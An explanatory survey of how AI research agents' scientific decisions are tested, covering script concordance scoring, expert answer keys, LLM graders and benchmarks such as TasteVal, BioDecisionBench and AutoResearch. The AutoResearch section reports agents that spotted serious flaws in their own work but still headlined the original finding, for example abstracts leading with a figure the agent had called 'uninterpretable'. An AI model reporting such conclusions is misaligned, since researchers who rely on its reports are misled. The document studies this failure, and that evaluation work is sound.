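*BioDecisionBench*, a set of test tasks from Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, includes a case that suggests how experts could share a mistake. In 2021, researchers reported that cancer patients who received immunotherapy earlier in the day survived longer. Many similar studies followed, and researchers planned at least 13 randomized trials. But patients who lived near the hospital tended to get earlier appointments, and living nearby also makes it easier to get care in general. In one analysis, the effect disappeared when "early" meant before 3:18 p.m. instead of before 3:48 p.m. A panel of cancer specialists who all overlooked these problems would have agreed with each other and produced a bad answer key.

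Elicit presents this case as a failure of reasoning and argues against running the trials. That view is debatable, since a randomized trial would remove the problem Elicit points out. Hindsight doesn't settle the matter either, because the first trial to report had positive results and its paper was then retracted.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problems with using people's past decisions as the answer key. In one of its tasks, a language model reads an emergency patient's notes and earns a mark if it picks the outcome in the hospital record. The ten possible outcomes include admission and discharge, but also some that no doctor chose, such as death and leaving without being seen. Mehandru and colleagues add that the number of free beds can influence a doctor's decision, and their test doesn't take this into account. Scientists have similar constraints.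 A laboratory may have run a detergent test because it had a bottle on the shelf, and an agent that preferred a better but slower test would lose the mark.

Trying the options avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but a single try can mislead. Suppose one experiment has a 70% chance of giving a clear answer and another has a 40% chance. If a laboratory runs each once, there is a 42% chance that only the better one succeeds (0.7 × 0.6) and a 12% chance that only the worse one does (0.4 × 0.3). So when only one succeeds, it is the worse one more than a fifth of the time. Repeating the experiments would fix this, but few laboratories have the time and money to repeat an eighteen-month project.

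### Should a test leave out questions on which experts disagree?

Wieman and Price consider a question unsuitable if experts don't answer it consistently. This rule makes scores more reliable. If half of biochemists would add detergent and half would order a fresh batch, a candidate's score would depend on who wrote the answer key.

The rule is compatible with Wieman and Price's definition of a decision as a choice made without enough information to be certain. They also say that there is enough information for a "well-educated guess", and experts can all make the same guess. For example, most biochemists might check for clumps first when they see a steep curve, even though none of them can be certain that it means clumps.

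Experts will disagree more often about decisions where the evidence is weaker, such as whether to give up on a compound after two ambiguous results, so the rule tends to remove these questions. The questions that remain mostly have settled answers in the field, which a language model has probably read in textbooks and published protocols. A laboratory deciding whether to trust an agent's judgment would learn most from the questions the rule removes.

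Sometimes experts disagree because the question is unclear. Zhang and colleagues used a consensus of experts as the standard for their heat-transfer test, but the experts differed on some decisions. Think-aloud interviews showed that their decisions depended on how they interpreted the problem's goal. For example, if the problem is to find a better way to insulate a pipe, one engineer may try to save energy and another to save money, and both may make good decisions.

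The tester could keep such a question by stating the goal, but candidates would then no longer have to work out the goal (decision 3). The tester could also ask candidates for their goal first and compare each candidate only with experts who had the same goal. This keeps that decision in the test but requires more experts. Testers should ask experts for their reasons before throwing out a question. If experts who share the same goal and facts still disagree, the disagreement probably reflects a real difference in judgment.

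Trainers can use such differences. In ShadowBox, a training method that Gary Klein helped develop, learners work through a scenario and rank the options at each decision point. They then compare their rankings and reasons with those of a panel of experts. A ranking reveals more than a single choice because it shows whether a learner put the experts' favorite second or last. Learners can also read the experts' reasons and conclude that the experts were wrong, which test takers cannot do.

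### The script concordance test

Medical educators have developed the script concordance test, which uses disagreement among experts in its scoring. It measures how closely a candidate's judgments match those of a panel of experienced doctors. A script here is a doctor's network of knowledge about how illnesses, symptoms and treatments are connected.

Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how to write a script concordance test. Each case begins with a short description of a patient that leaves out important information. Each question then suggests a diagnosis or treatment, adds a new finding, and asks how strongly the finding supports or counts against the suggestion. Candidates answer on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means the finding makes no difference.

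The same format could work for the biochemist's compound. If you were thinking that the compound really binds to the enzyme, and you then found that the effect went from none to full over a fourfold rise in concentration, how likely would binding now be? The panellists answer separately, and the credit for each answer is:

credit = votes for the chosen answer ÷ votes for the most popular answer

Suppose that six of ten panellists choose −1 (less likely), three choose −2 (much less likely) and one chooses 0.

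| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 3/6 = 0.5 | 6/6 = 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The candidate's score for the whole test is the average credit, as a percentage. Even experts won't get 100%. The ten panellists would average 0.77 on this question, because four of them didn't choose the most popular answer.

Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, who support the test, explain that its scoring reflects differences between experts because the test assesses how people interpret medical information under uncertainty. Fournier and colleagues add that questions on which the panel's answers vary are better at distinguishing candidates with more clinical experience from those with less, although such questions would count as poor in an ordinary multiple-choice test. But they don't want the votes spread very widely, because then they are mostly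 noise.

Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 panellists for important exams. Panels of fewer than 10 give less dependable results, and going above 20 helps only slightly. Fifteen doctors who treat chest pain are easy to find, but there may not be 15 people in the world who know a particular enzyme well.

### Why a cautious candidate can beat a knowledgeable one

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) conclude that nobody should use this scoring method. One of their objections is that it can produce illogical answer keys. For example, if five panellists choose −1 and five choose +1, candidates get full marks whether they say the finding makes the diagnosis less likely or more likely, but no marks if they say it makes no difference.

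They also object that studies of the test's reliability have generally ignored errors that come from the panel. Different panelists would have voted differently and produced a different key, so a candidate's score depends partly on who was on the panel.

Lineberry and colleagues' most damaging finding, from a reanalysis of scores from an earlier test, is that candidates could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2, the ends of the scale. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the candidates who used the scale as intended.

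Two example questions show how this can happen. On the first, six panellists choose −1, two choose −2 and two choose 0. On the second, six choose +1, two choose +2 and two choose 0. A test-taker who answers 0 earns a third of a mark on each question without knowing which way the evidence points, while one who answers +2 earns nothing on the first and a third of a mark on the second. The choice of questions can add to the problem. As Fournier and colleagues observe, questions with a clear answer are often those where most of the panel chooses −2 or +2, so a test writer who prefers questions that divide the panel will remove many whose best answer is extreme.

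Fournier and colleagues had already advised test writers to spread the right answers across the scale, because test-wise students would notice if most were −1 or +1. Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin replied to the critics in *Scoring the Script Concordance Test: not a black and white issue* (2013). The critics answered with a 2014 letter, *Script concordance tests: strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence*.

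By 2018, Lubarsky accepted that answering 0 to every question inflates scores and significantly threatens the test's validity, although random guessing doesn't raise scores. The proposed solution is to limit the number of questions for which 0 is the panel's most popular answer. This would reduce the advantage of always answering 0. It might do little about candidates who know which way the evidence points but always answer −1 or +1 to be safe.

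Supporters can also point out that scores rise with experience, as they should if the test measures clinical judgment. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. But scores could also rise because doctors become more cautious with experience and choose extreme answers less often, so this evidence doesn't answer the critics' main objection.

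### How language models did

For *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), McCoy, Swamy and colleagues collected 750 script concordance questions from ten sets used in different countries and specialties. Nine of the ten sets had never been public, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

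The researchers tested four models at first and ten in the version published in *NEJM AI*. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the published version. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The best models matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All the models did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

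McCoy and colleagues describe the models as strikingly overconfident. The models often chose extreme answers and missed cases where a finding should make no difference. According to Lineberry and colleagues, the scoring method penalizes both tendencies too heavily. Some of the gap between models and doctors may therefore reflect how they use the scale and not how well they judge the evidence. Researchers could check this by scoring only the direction of each answer, so that −2 counts the same as −1 and +2 the same as +1. If the gap remained, it would mean the models were misjudging the evidence.

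PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained this way, did score lower than GPT-4o, which wasn't. But o3 also had this training and scored highest, so these results don't show that the training caused the lower score. They are also weak evidence about today's models, which are several generations newer.

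Mehandru and colleagues later built a similar test from the notes of 194 emergency patients. The model receives new evidence in stages and, at each stage, rates how the evidence affects one possible diagnosis and ranks all of them. Two emergency physicians answered each question separately and a third settled their disagreements, so the key has one agreed answer per question rather than a spread of votes. Answers close to the agreed one lose less credit than distant ones, so a model that gives +2 where the physicians gave +1 loses only a little.

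The two physicians gave exactly the same rating 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses were closer, with a correlation of 0.77. Among the eight models, GPT-5.2 came closest to the physicians' agreed final ranking, with a correlation of 0.63. So the models agreed with the physicians less than the physicians agreed with each other, though the comparison is rough because the models were compared with the agreed ranking rather than with each physician's own. Letting GPT-5.2 reason at length before answering did not significantly change how well it updated its judgments.

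When the researchers also gave GPT-5.2 the physicians' reasons at every stage, its correlation rose to 0.84. This might mean that the model has the medical knowledge but trouble applying it. However, the physicians say in one of the reasons which diagnosis is least likely, so some of the improvement probably came from reading the answer. Mehandru and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons may have helped by directing the models to the most relevant diagnosis.

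### When an agent chooses better than the panel

Suppose an agent sees the steep curve and proposes repeating the measurement with ten times as much enzyme. If none of the ten panellists thought of this, the agent gets no credit, even if its test is better than detergent. Any answer key based on expert opinion gives the highest score to whoever agrees with the experts. An agent that makes better decisions than they do loses marks, and its score looks the same as that of an agent that chose badly.

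A tester could show the panel such an answer and the agent's reasons for it, without revealing that they came from an AI, and let the panellists vote again. This takes little work and would catch good ideas that nobody had thought of. But language models can argue persuasively for bad ideas, and the panel may reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar.

An experiment can settle the question more convincingly. The tester could take 100 compounds that other methods have already sorted into those that clump and those that really bind, and have a laboratory run both tests on each. If the agent's test sorts 95 correctly and the detergent test sorts 80, the agent was right and the key should change. Comparing the tests on many compounds also avoids most of the luck involved in judging a choice by how one project turned out.

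It makes sense to run most of the experiments on questions where the agent and the panel disagree, because the key may be marking the agent's correct answers wrong there. But the tester should also run some on questions where they agree. The agent learned much of what it knows from experts' writing, so it may share their mistakes, and a key based on expert opinion would count those mistakes as correct.

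Experiments like this are practical for decisions with quick results, such as how to check an assay, but hardly for choosing a research topic.

### Language models as graders

Open answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, need a judge as well as a key. An expert may take an hour to mark an agent's five-page plan, so testers often have another language model do the marking with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should make.

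For *BioDecisionBench*, Elicit worked with pharmaceutical researchers and executives to write rubrics for 40 tasks about decisions in drug development. The rubric for the question about immunotherapy timing lists 31 points, such as noticing that patients who live nearby get earlier appointments. Three language models mark each answer, and Elicit averages their scores.

Elicit's own agent scored highest with 76.6%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (68.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (66.3%). These results call for caution because Elicit also wrote the test, and Claude Opus 5 was both a contestant and one of the three graders. In addition, Elicit's agent revises its answers using guidance on common families of reasoning errors. The rubrics come from cases of failed reasoning, so this guidance may have steered the agent towards points on the rubric. Elicit found that its agent did no better than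 the others without this step. The company doesn't report how often its graders agreed with human experts, which readers would need to know to judge whether an eight-point lead is meaningful.

Rubrics can also reward long answers. Brodeur and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview outscored doctors on several sets of medical cases. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd argues that the scoring favored the model because it wrote much longer answers. In one case, the model gave a reasonable plan but added an unnecessary bone marrow biopsy and four specialist referrals, and still earned the rating "helpful". Its advantage was small or absent on measures that required focused judgment. In research, unnecessary experiments waste time and money, so a rubric should deduct marks for them.

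In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared possible graders for a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, which includes McCoy's 750 questions. They had several language models grade the same answers, picked the answers on which the models disagreed most, and asked people to say which model had graded better, without knowing which model was which. GPT-5 mini did well on most kinds of question. Gemini 3 Flash was an excellent grader in general but far too lenient when it had to give a numerical score. This suggests asking the grader whether an answer makes each point on the rubric and having a program calculate the score.

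Warner and colleagues also noticed that some newer models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, which they call both a benefit and a problem. Such a grader might give credit to an agent that had chosen better than the panel. But it would be replacing the experts' judgment with its own, and if it made the same mistake as the agent, it would mark the mistake as correct.

Testers can check a grader by having two experts separately mark a sample of the answers it graded. If the grader agrees with each expert about as often as the experts agree with each other, it is probably good enough to replace one of them. The sample should include long answers padded with bad ideas and correct answers that the rubric doesn't mention, because a grader that does well on ordinary answers may still fail on these.

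## What have tests of AI agents' research decisions found so far?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have used critical decision interviews to build a published test of AI research agents. Test designers have taken their decision points from published papers, laboratory records, their own experience or schemes they wrote themselves. Papers and lab records can show what researchers did, but seldom which cue prompted it or what a novice would have done instead, so these tests lack much of the information an interview would supply.

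Scientists helped refine the tasks and every marking criterion of *EurekaBench* (2026) in long discussions with its designers. In the resulting tasks, an agent has to find the mechanism behind puzzling observations, but the discussions did not produce a list of decisions. *BLADE* (2024), a test of data analysis, draws on earlier studies of the steps that analysts go through. It contains 188 multiple-choice questions and a key of 536 analysis decisions for 12 real datasets, and the key allows for several justifiable approaches to the same question. The Center for Open Science is developing a similar benchmark about analyses in which researchers could reasonably make different choices, according to its *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*.

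### Rules written by the test designers

Zeng and colleagues have come closest to testing research decisions one by one. They turned ten of their 24 decision types into 2,000 short cases. In some, the model has to say whether there is enough evidence, and in others, whether a project should continue in the same direction. A program generated the cases from rules and supplied the right answers, so the cases don't record decisions that scientists made.

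Zeng and colleagues trained a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) on cases from two research fields and tested it on a field it hadn't seen. It chose the right answer 89.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model without this training. On three-choice questions about whether the evidence was sufficient, the small model got every answer right, while DeepSeek scored 34%, about what guessing would give.

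The small model's higher score is not a good reason to think it judges evidence better than DeepSeek, because it had trained on hundreds of examples of how the rules work and DeepSeek hadn't. Zeng and colleagues accurately describe their benchmark as measuring agreement with explicit rules. They also had another model answer 60 cases from an earlier version of the benchmark without seeing the answer key, and it agreed with the key on only 15. Either that model judged badly or a sensible outsider wouldn't guess the rules. Giving the same cases to scientists would help show which.

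### Choosing experiments that someone else runs

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments by giving the programming to a second agent. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The second agent, called the Coder, writes and runs the program and reports the results, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so every Researcher faces the same risk of bugs like the one that misled Agent C in the yeast example.

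Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model, and keep the details secret so that no model can train on them. Each run gets 40 hours on one graphics chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same Coder and budget. The best human attempt at each task is the standard for comparison.

The main score, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same result. If the expert's final score took 40 hours of chip time and the model reached that score in 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.84, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.30. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers often differ enormously.

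Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring chip time, have doubled only every 14.6 months. These rates may differ partly because progress slows late in a run. If the last small improvement took the expert 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better could reach the same score much earlier.

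The multiplier is still an outcome score and doesn't grade individual choices. But since every Researcher works with the same Coder, differences in the multiplier should come mostly from which experiments the Researchers chose and what they concluded from them. Using a separate Coder doesn't seem to hurt performance. When Opus 4.8 did the whole job alone, its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as with a separate Coder.

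An agent can score well overall and still make some decisions poorly. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the humans usually changed one thing at a time. Its multiplier was still about 1.7, though the confidence interval includes values below 1. So Fable 5.1 may have matched the best experts overall but been worse at judging whether a result is believable (decision 18).

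This weakness may have little effect on agents' scores, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that scoring has little noise. But in the laboratories Dunbar studied, a researcher who trusted every surprising result the first time would have wasted a lot of effort.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model check 540 of the final submissions for originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods, and 8% changed part of a known method. The tasks evidently didn't require much invention, so they can't show whether models would invent when necessary.

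### When the problem leaves something out

*Examining the potential and pitfalls of ChatGPT in science and engineering problem-solving*, a 2023 study co-written by Wieman, found that GPT-4 solved 62.5% of physics problems that supplied all the necessary data, but only 8.3% of realistic problems that left some out. To solve the realistic problems, it had to decide what was missing (decision 13) and which assumptions were reasonable (decision 10).

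GPT-4's low score from 2023 is poor evidence about current models. Jaffe and Sherburn made a related comparison with newer models. On four of their tasks, they withheld the scoring method and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts knew the scoring method.

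How the models handled the missing information is more revealing than the size of the drop. Both made their own test sets to measure progress in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 seems to have chosen its test sets with more regard for their purpose, which was to estimate performance on the hidden test.

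### What agents do with evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked at the individual steps agents took. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas. Some tasks were mostly routine, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to test hypotheses, for example by adding reagents to a solution to find out which metals it contained.

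The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the runs, for instance as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief. The model also marked which steps depended on which others. A program could then search for patterns that the researchers had drawn partly from the philosophy of science and partly from the runs themselves.

| Pattern | Share of the labeled runs |
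|---|---|
| The agent got a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It changed a belief because the evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Some of these patterns aren't always mistakes. Agents left results unused most often in routine tasks (82% of runs), which were also the tasks they did best. A standard simulation produces a lot of output that nobody needs. Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is right may have no need to revise it. Unused results are more worrying in hypothesis-driven tasks, where they occurred in 60% of runs, because even the best agents scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two of those tasks.

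Ríos-García and colleagues compared the agents with an ideal of scientific reasoning that real scientists may also fall short of. The biologists Dunbar studied usually blamed the method first when a result surprised them, so someone who coded their meetings the same way might also find few changes of belief. To learn whether agents treat evidence worse than scientists do, researchers would have to give both the same tasks and label their steps the same way.

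The labels seem fairly reliable. On a sample of 25 runs, human coders agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with Claude 95.7% of the time. The agreement with Claude is partly by design, since an expert had revised Claude's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own reading. A bigger problem is that the agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are all several generations behind the best current models.

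In another experiment, the researchers restarted tasks partway through, giving each agent the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On routine tasks, one or two good steps improved the results. On tasks such as identifying metals or working out the structure of a molecule, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. A good start on these tasks didn't lead agents to make good decisions later, and a test that scored only the first experiment would not have shown this.

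### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less tidy problems. Its designers drew 100 research tasks from a pool of 5,878 published papers. The agent is told what scientists knew before the paper and what they were trying to explain or solve, but not how they did it. In 70 of the tasks, the agent has no score to aim for, so it has to judge the quality of its own work.

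Eight combinations of model and harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools) attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. Experts read complete runs and identified 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge then looked for these failures in all 800 runs, checking the agents' reports against their code, data and logs.

In the most common failure, which appeared in 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a serious flaw when it reviewed its own work but reported the original conclusion anyway. In one run, the agent tested whether a simple model could predict how much heating and cooling a building needs, and reported that the model's error was 22.4% lower than a neural network's. But the neural network had learned almost nothing, so beating it meant little. The agent acknowledged this in the review section of its report, where it called the finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract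 still opened with the 22.4% figure.

This agent would score too high on the leaf-disease test described earlier if the tester only asked how far it trusted the result, because it could give an excellent answer. Unlike Agent E, it noticed the problem without help, but it did nothing about it. Testers should therefore score how a doubt affects the agent's conclusion, not only whether the agent mentions it in its notes.

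In another run, the agent had trouble setting priorities (decision 14). Its score was the average over six problems, and it scored −12.1 on one and between −2.4 and 0.9 on the others. The agent correctly identified the −12.1 as its main weakness, made one more unsuccessful attempt at that problem, and then spent its remaining effort on one it had already done well on. This raised the average only from −2.03 to −1.96. The designers count this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. However, in its log, the agent justified moving on by saying that the data limited how well anyone could do. If that was right, the choice was sensible.

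There are good reasons to treat the 82.5% with caution. On 50 runs that experts had also labeled, about 15% of the failures the judge reported were not in the experts' labels, and the judge missed about 19% of the failures the experts had labeled. The designers say that failures of self-review are among the hardest to label consistently, and they don't report the judge's accuracy for each kind of failure. An automatic check also sent the judge's analysis back if it wasn't detailed enough, which may have led it to report more faults. Some agents may have run out of time or budget before they could fix anything.

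The method also counts only failures. If an agent finds five flaws, fixes four and leaves one, the run still counts towards the 82.5%. To score the decision properly, the judge would also have to count the flaws that agents fixed.

### Recognizing a dead end

For *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior PhD students, to write tasks based on their own frustrations with AI agents. The resulting benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks. Thirteen of them concern what the team calls mindset, such as disagreeing with an instruction or recognizing that a line of research is going nowhere.

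Claude Opus 4.7 passed ten of the thirteen tasks in each of three harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed ten in one harness and six in another. Each task accounts for almost eight percentage points of the score, so the benchmark can't precisely measure how good any model is at this kind of judgment.

The individual tasks are more informative. In one, the agent had to suggest research directions without returning to ones that had already been rejected. Opus 4.7 submitted essentially the same direction twice in different words when it ran in a harness called Hermes Agent, but kept its suggestions distinct in a simpler harness. In another task, the agent reviewed a paper whose experimental results all ended in the same digit, a strong sign that someone had made them up. The agent noticed this in only one of the 16 combinations of model and harness. In most of the others, it found minor flaws instead.

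Wang and colleagues consider this pattern obvious to a human reader, and it may be, but they tested only agents. They also looked for tasks that people find easy and agents are likely to get wrong, so the pass rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary research. Nearly all the tasks took agents less than ten minutes. Giving up an idea after ten minutes is much easier than giving up a project after six months, though an AI agent may be less attached to its past efforts than a person.

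### Messy data, laboratories and drug development

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on realistic data from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The tasks come from published experiments and experts' private projects, and only 98 of 647 candidate tasks passed the quality checks. An agent receives raw or imperfect data and must decide how to clean it, how to analyze it and what conclusions it supports.

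GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 57.38 points out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 57.31. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the answers, using the same harness. The grader wasn't shown which model wrote each answer, but it may still have given higher scores to answers like its own, so the 0.07-point lead isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5.

The best model varied by field. GPT-5.6 Sol led in biology and Opus 5 led in chemistry and materials science. Qwen3.8-Max led in physics, although it was well behind the other two overall. This fits Wieman and Price's view that good decisions depend on knowledge of the field. But the 98 tasks were divided among the fields, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

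Zhang and colleagues found that agents often had trouble turning scientific knowledge into a procedure for the task, much like the physics students who knew the right equations but didn't use them. The agents also struggled to combine different types of evidence and to correct themselves. The main scores don't separate these weaknesses from poor execution, so the 57 points don't measure decisions alone.

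The harness made a big difference in this test. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22 in one harness and 38 in another, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47 in the first and 33 in the second. Ríos-García and colleagues had concluded that the harness hardly matters, because it accounted for 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, compared with 41.4% for the AI model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two simple ways of connecting a model to its tools, and commercial harnesses differ in many more respects. Researchers should therefore report the harness as well as the model with each decision score.

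Tests of laboratory work are harder to build because someone has to run the experiments. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), an AI agent plays the part of the laboratory and returns results to the agent being tested, using calculators and materials from real research records. The 52 tasks include finding the cause of a failed experiment, and each has a budget. Some materials are scarce and can't be replaced, so the order of experiments matters. Routes replayed from the original records scored 97.8 out of 100 on average, so the simulated laboratories handle the original researchers' choices well. It is harder to establish whether they return realistic results when an agent tries something different.

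The tasks in *BioDecisionBench*, from Elicit, involve bigger decisions, such as whether to start a clinical trial. Elicit derived all 40 tasks from 26 cases in which people had reasoned badly. One task concerns a gene therapy for a muscle disease. The therapy received accelerated approval, largely because treated animals produced a substitute protein and had healthier muscles, but it later failed to meet the main goal of its trial. The rubric gives credit for reasons to doubt that the protein was a good sign of benefit.

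Every case in *BioDecisionBench* is a failure, so an agent could do well by being suspicious of everything. The test needs some cases in which the drug worked and the early evidence was trustworthy, just as the leaf-disease test needed a second version in which the improvement was real. Three agents specialized for science scored 46% to 49%, well below the general-purpose models, so specialization alone evidently doesn't help much here.

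### Choosing the question

Most of these tests begin after someone has chosen the problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers provided the answer key. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers themselves agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time.

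Baig and colleagues let the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the pairs the researchers were confident about. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the close calls. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so the test shows that Fable 5 judges differently from these researchers but can't establish that it judges worse, though it probably does.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions. The comparison is useful because it tests both abilities in the same field. But it covers only one scientist's work, and a leading researcher's published questions are a high standard because the worst ideas seldom get published.

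AI companies seem to leave decisions about research agendas and budgets to people. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment of four leading AI companies that found no sign of agents making these decisions. In the *rTaste* benchmark, each agent proposes five inexpensive experiments, so it has to come up with ideas as well as judge them.

### Which of the 29 decisions do the tests cover?

None of these tests uses Price and colleagues' list, so matching them to its six groups takes some judgment. The table leaves out tests still in development and lists a test under a group if it covers at least one of that group's decisions.

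| Group | Tests | Coverage | Hardly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and goals (1–3) | Baig and colleagues; Hall and Myers; *rTaste* | Thin, and limited to a few fields | Whether a problem fits the researcher's expertise (2) |
| Framing the problem (4–9) | *EurekaBench*; *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Thin, and mostly indirect | Which predictive model applies (5); whether the problem is solvable (9) |
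| Planning (10–15) | Jaffe and Sherburn; *TwinLab-Bench*; Zeng and colleagues | Good for experiments on computers, thinner for laboratories | Which simplifications are appropriate (10) |
| Interpreting information and choosing solutions (16–22) | *BLADE*; Zhang and colleagues; Elicit; Ríos-García and colleagues | The best, across many fields | How to organize the information (17) |
| Reflecting (23–26) | Wang and colleagues; *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Moderate, mostly as counts of failures | Whether earlier simplifications still hold (23) |
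| Implications and communication (27–29) | *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Very thin: mainly whether the report is honest | Who the audience is (28) |

Tests have mostly covered decisions that can be scored quickly. A computer can run another experiment overnight, but finding out whether a research question was worth asking may take years. Zeng and colleagues cover when an agent should ask a person for help, which is not among the 29 decisions. They take the correct answers from rules, though, and a scientist might well want to be asked more or less often.

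Agents may now be better than experts at planning experiments but poor at choosing questions and at acting on their own doubts. However, the evidence for good planning comes from short AI experiments with clear scores, the evidence about doubts comes from older models working on open problems, and the answer keys for choosing questions are based largely on human preferences. Only Hall and Myers compared planning with the choice of question in a single test.

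The choice of a predictive model (5) came up in every structured interview by Price's group, yet none of these tests scores it separately. *EurekaBench* comes closest, because its agents have to find a mechanism. But an agent could find the right mechanism without choosing its experiments well, and vice versa.

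## Does a good decision score show that the agent has a predictive model like an expert's?

A good decision score is weak evidence that an agent has an expert's predictive model, because different models of a problem often recommend the same action. Suppose two agents see the steep curve that made the biochemist suspicious and decide to add detergent. Agent F thinks, as she did, that the compound forms clumps that soak up the enzyme. Agent G thinks that single molecules of the compound stick loosely to the enzyme and stop it working once there are enough of them, and that detergent washes them off. Both models explain the steep curve and the effect of detergent, and a test that scores only the choice gives both agents full marks.

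The two models make different predictions about other experiments. Suppose someone spins the compound in a centrifuge, then adds enzyme to the liquid at the top. F predicts that the blocking will disappear, because the clumps have sunk, while G predicts no change, because single molecules are too light to sink. A tester learns more about an agent's model by asking it to predict this result than by asking which experiment to run.

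Good choices may even be especially poor evidence of an agent's predictive model. An experiment is useful if its results can distinguish between competing explanations, so people who believe different explanations should all want to run it. In the yeast example, a biologist who blamed the medium and one who blamed the incubator would both have ordered the crossed experiment.

### How many choices would it take?

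Suppose an agent with F's model matches the answer key on 90% of items, and an agent with G's model does so on 85%. The agent being tested has F's model, but the tester doesn't know this and initially considers the two models equally likely.

Each keyed choice multiplies the odds in favor of F's model by 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. Each other choice multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.67, so one miss cancels about seven hits. To get the average effect of an item, the tester takes the logarithm of each multiplier, so that the effects add up, and weights it by how often it occurs:

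0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.85) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.15) = 0.0514 − 0.0405 = 0.0109

The expected log-likelihood ratio per item is about 0.0109. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.00, so reaching them takes about 3.00 ÷ 0.0109 = 275 items on average.

Now suppose each item asks for a prediction, like the one about the centrifuge. An agent with F's model gives the keyed prediction 90% of the time, but one with G's model gives it only 20% of the time:

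0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.20) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.80) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146

About three items are enough on average, since 3.00 ÷ 1.146 is 2.6. Two predictions in a row that match the key bring the odds to just over 20 to 1 (4.5 × 4.5).

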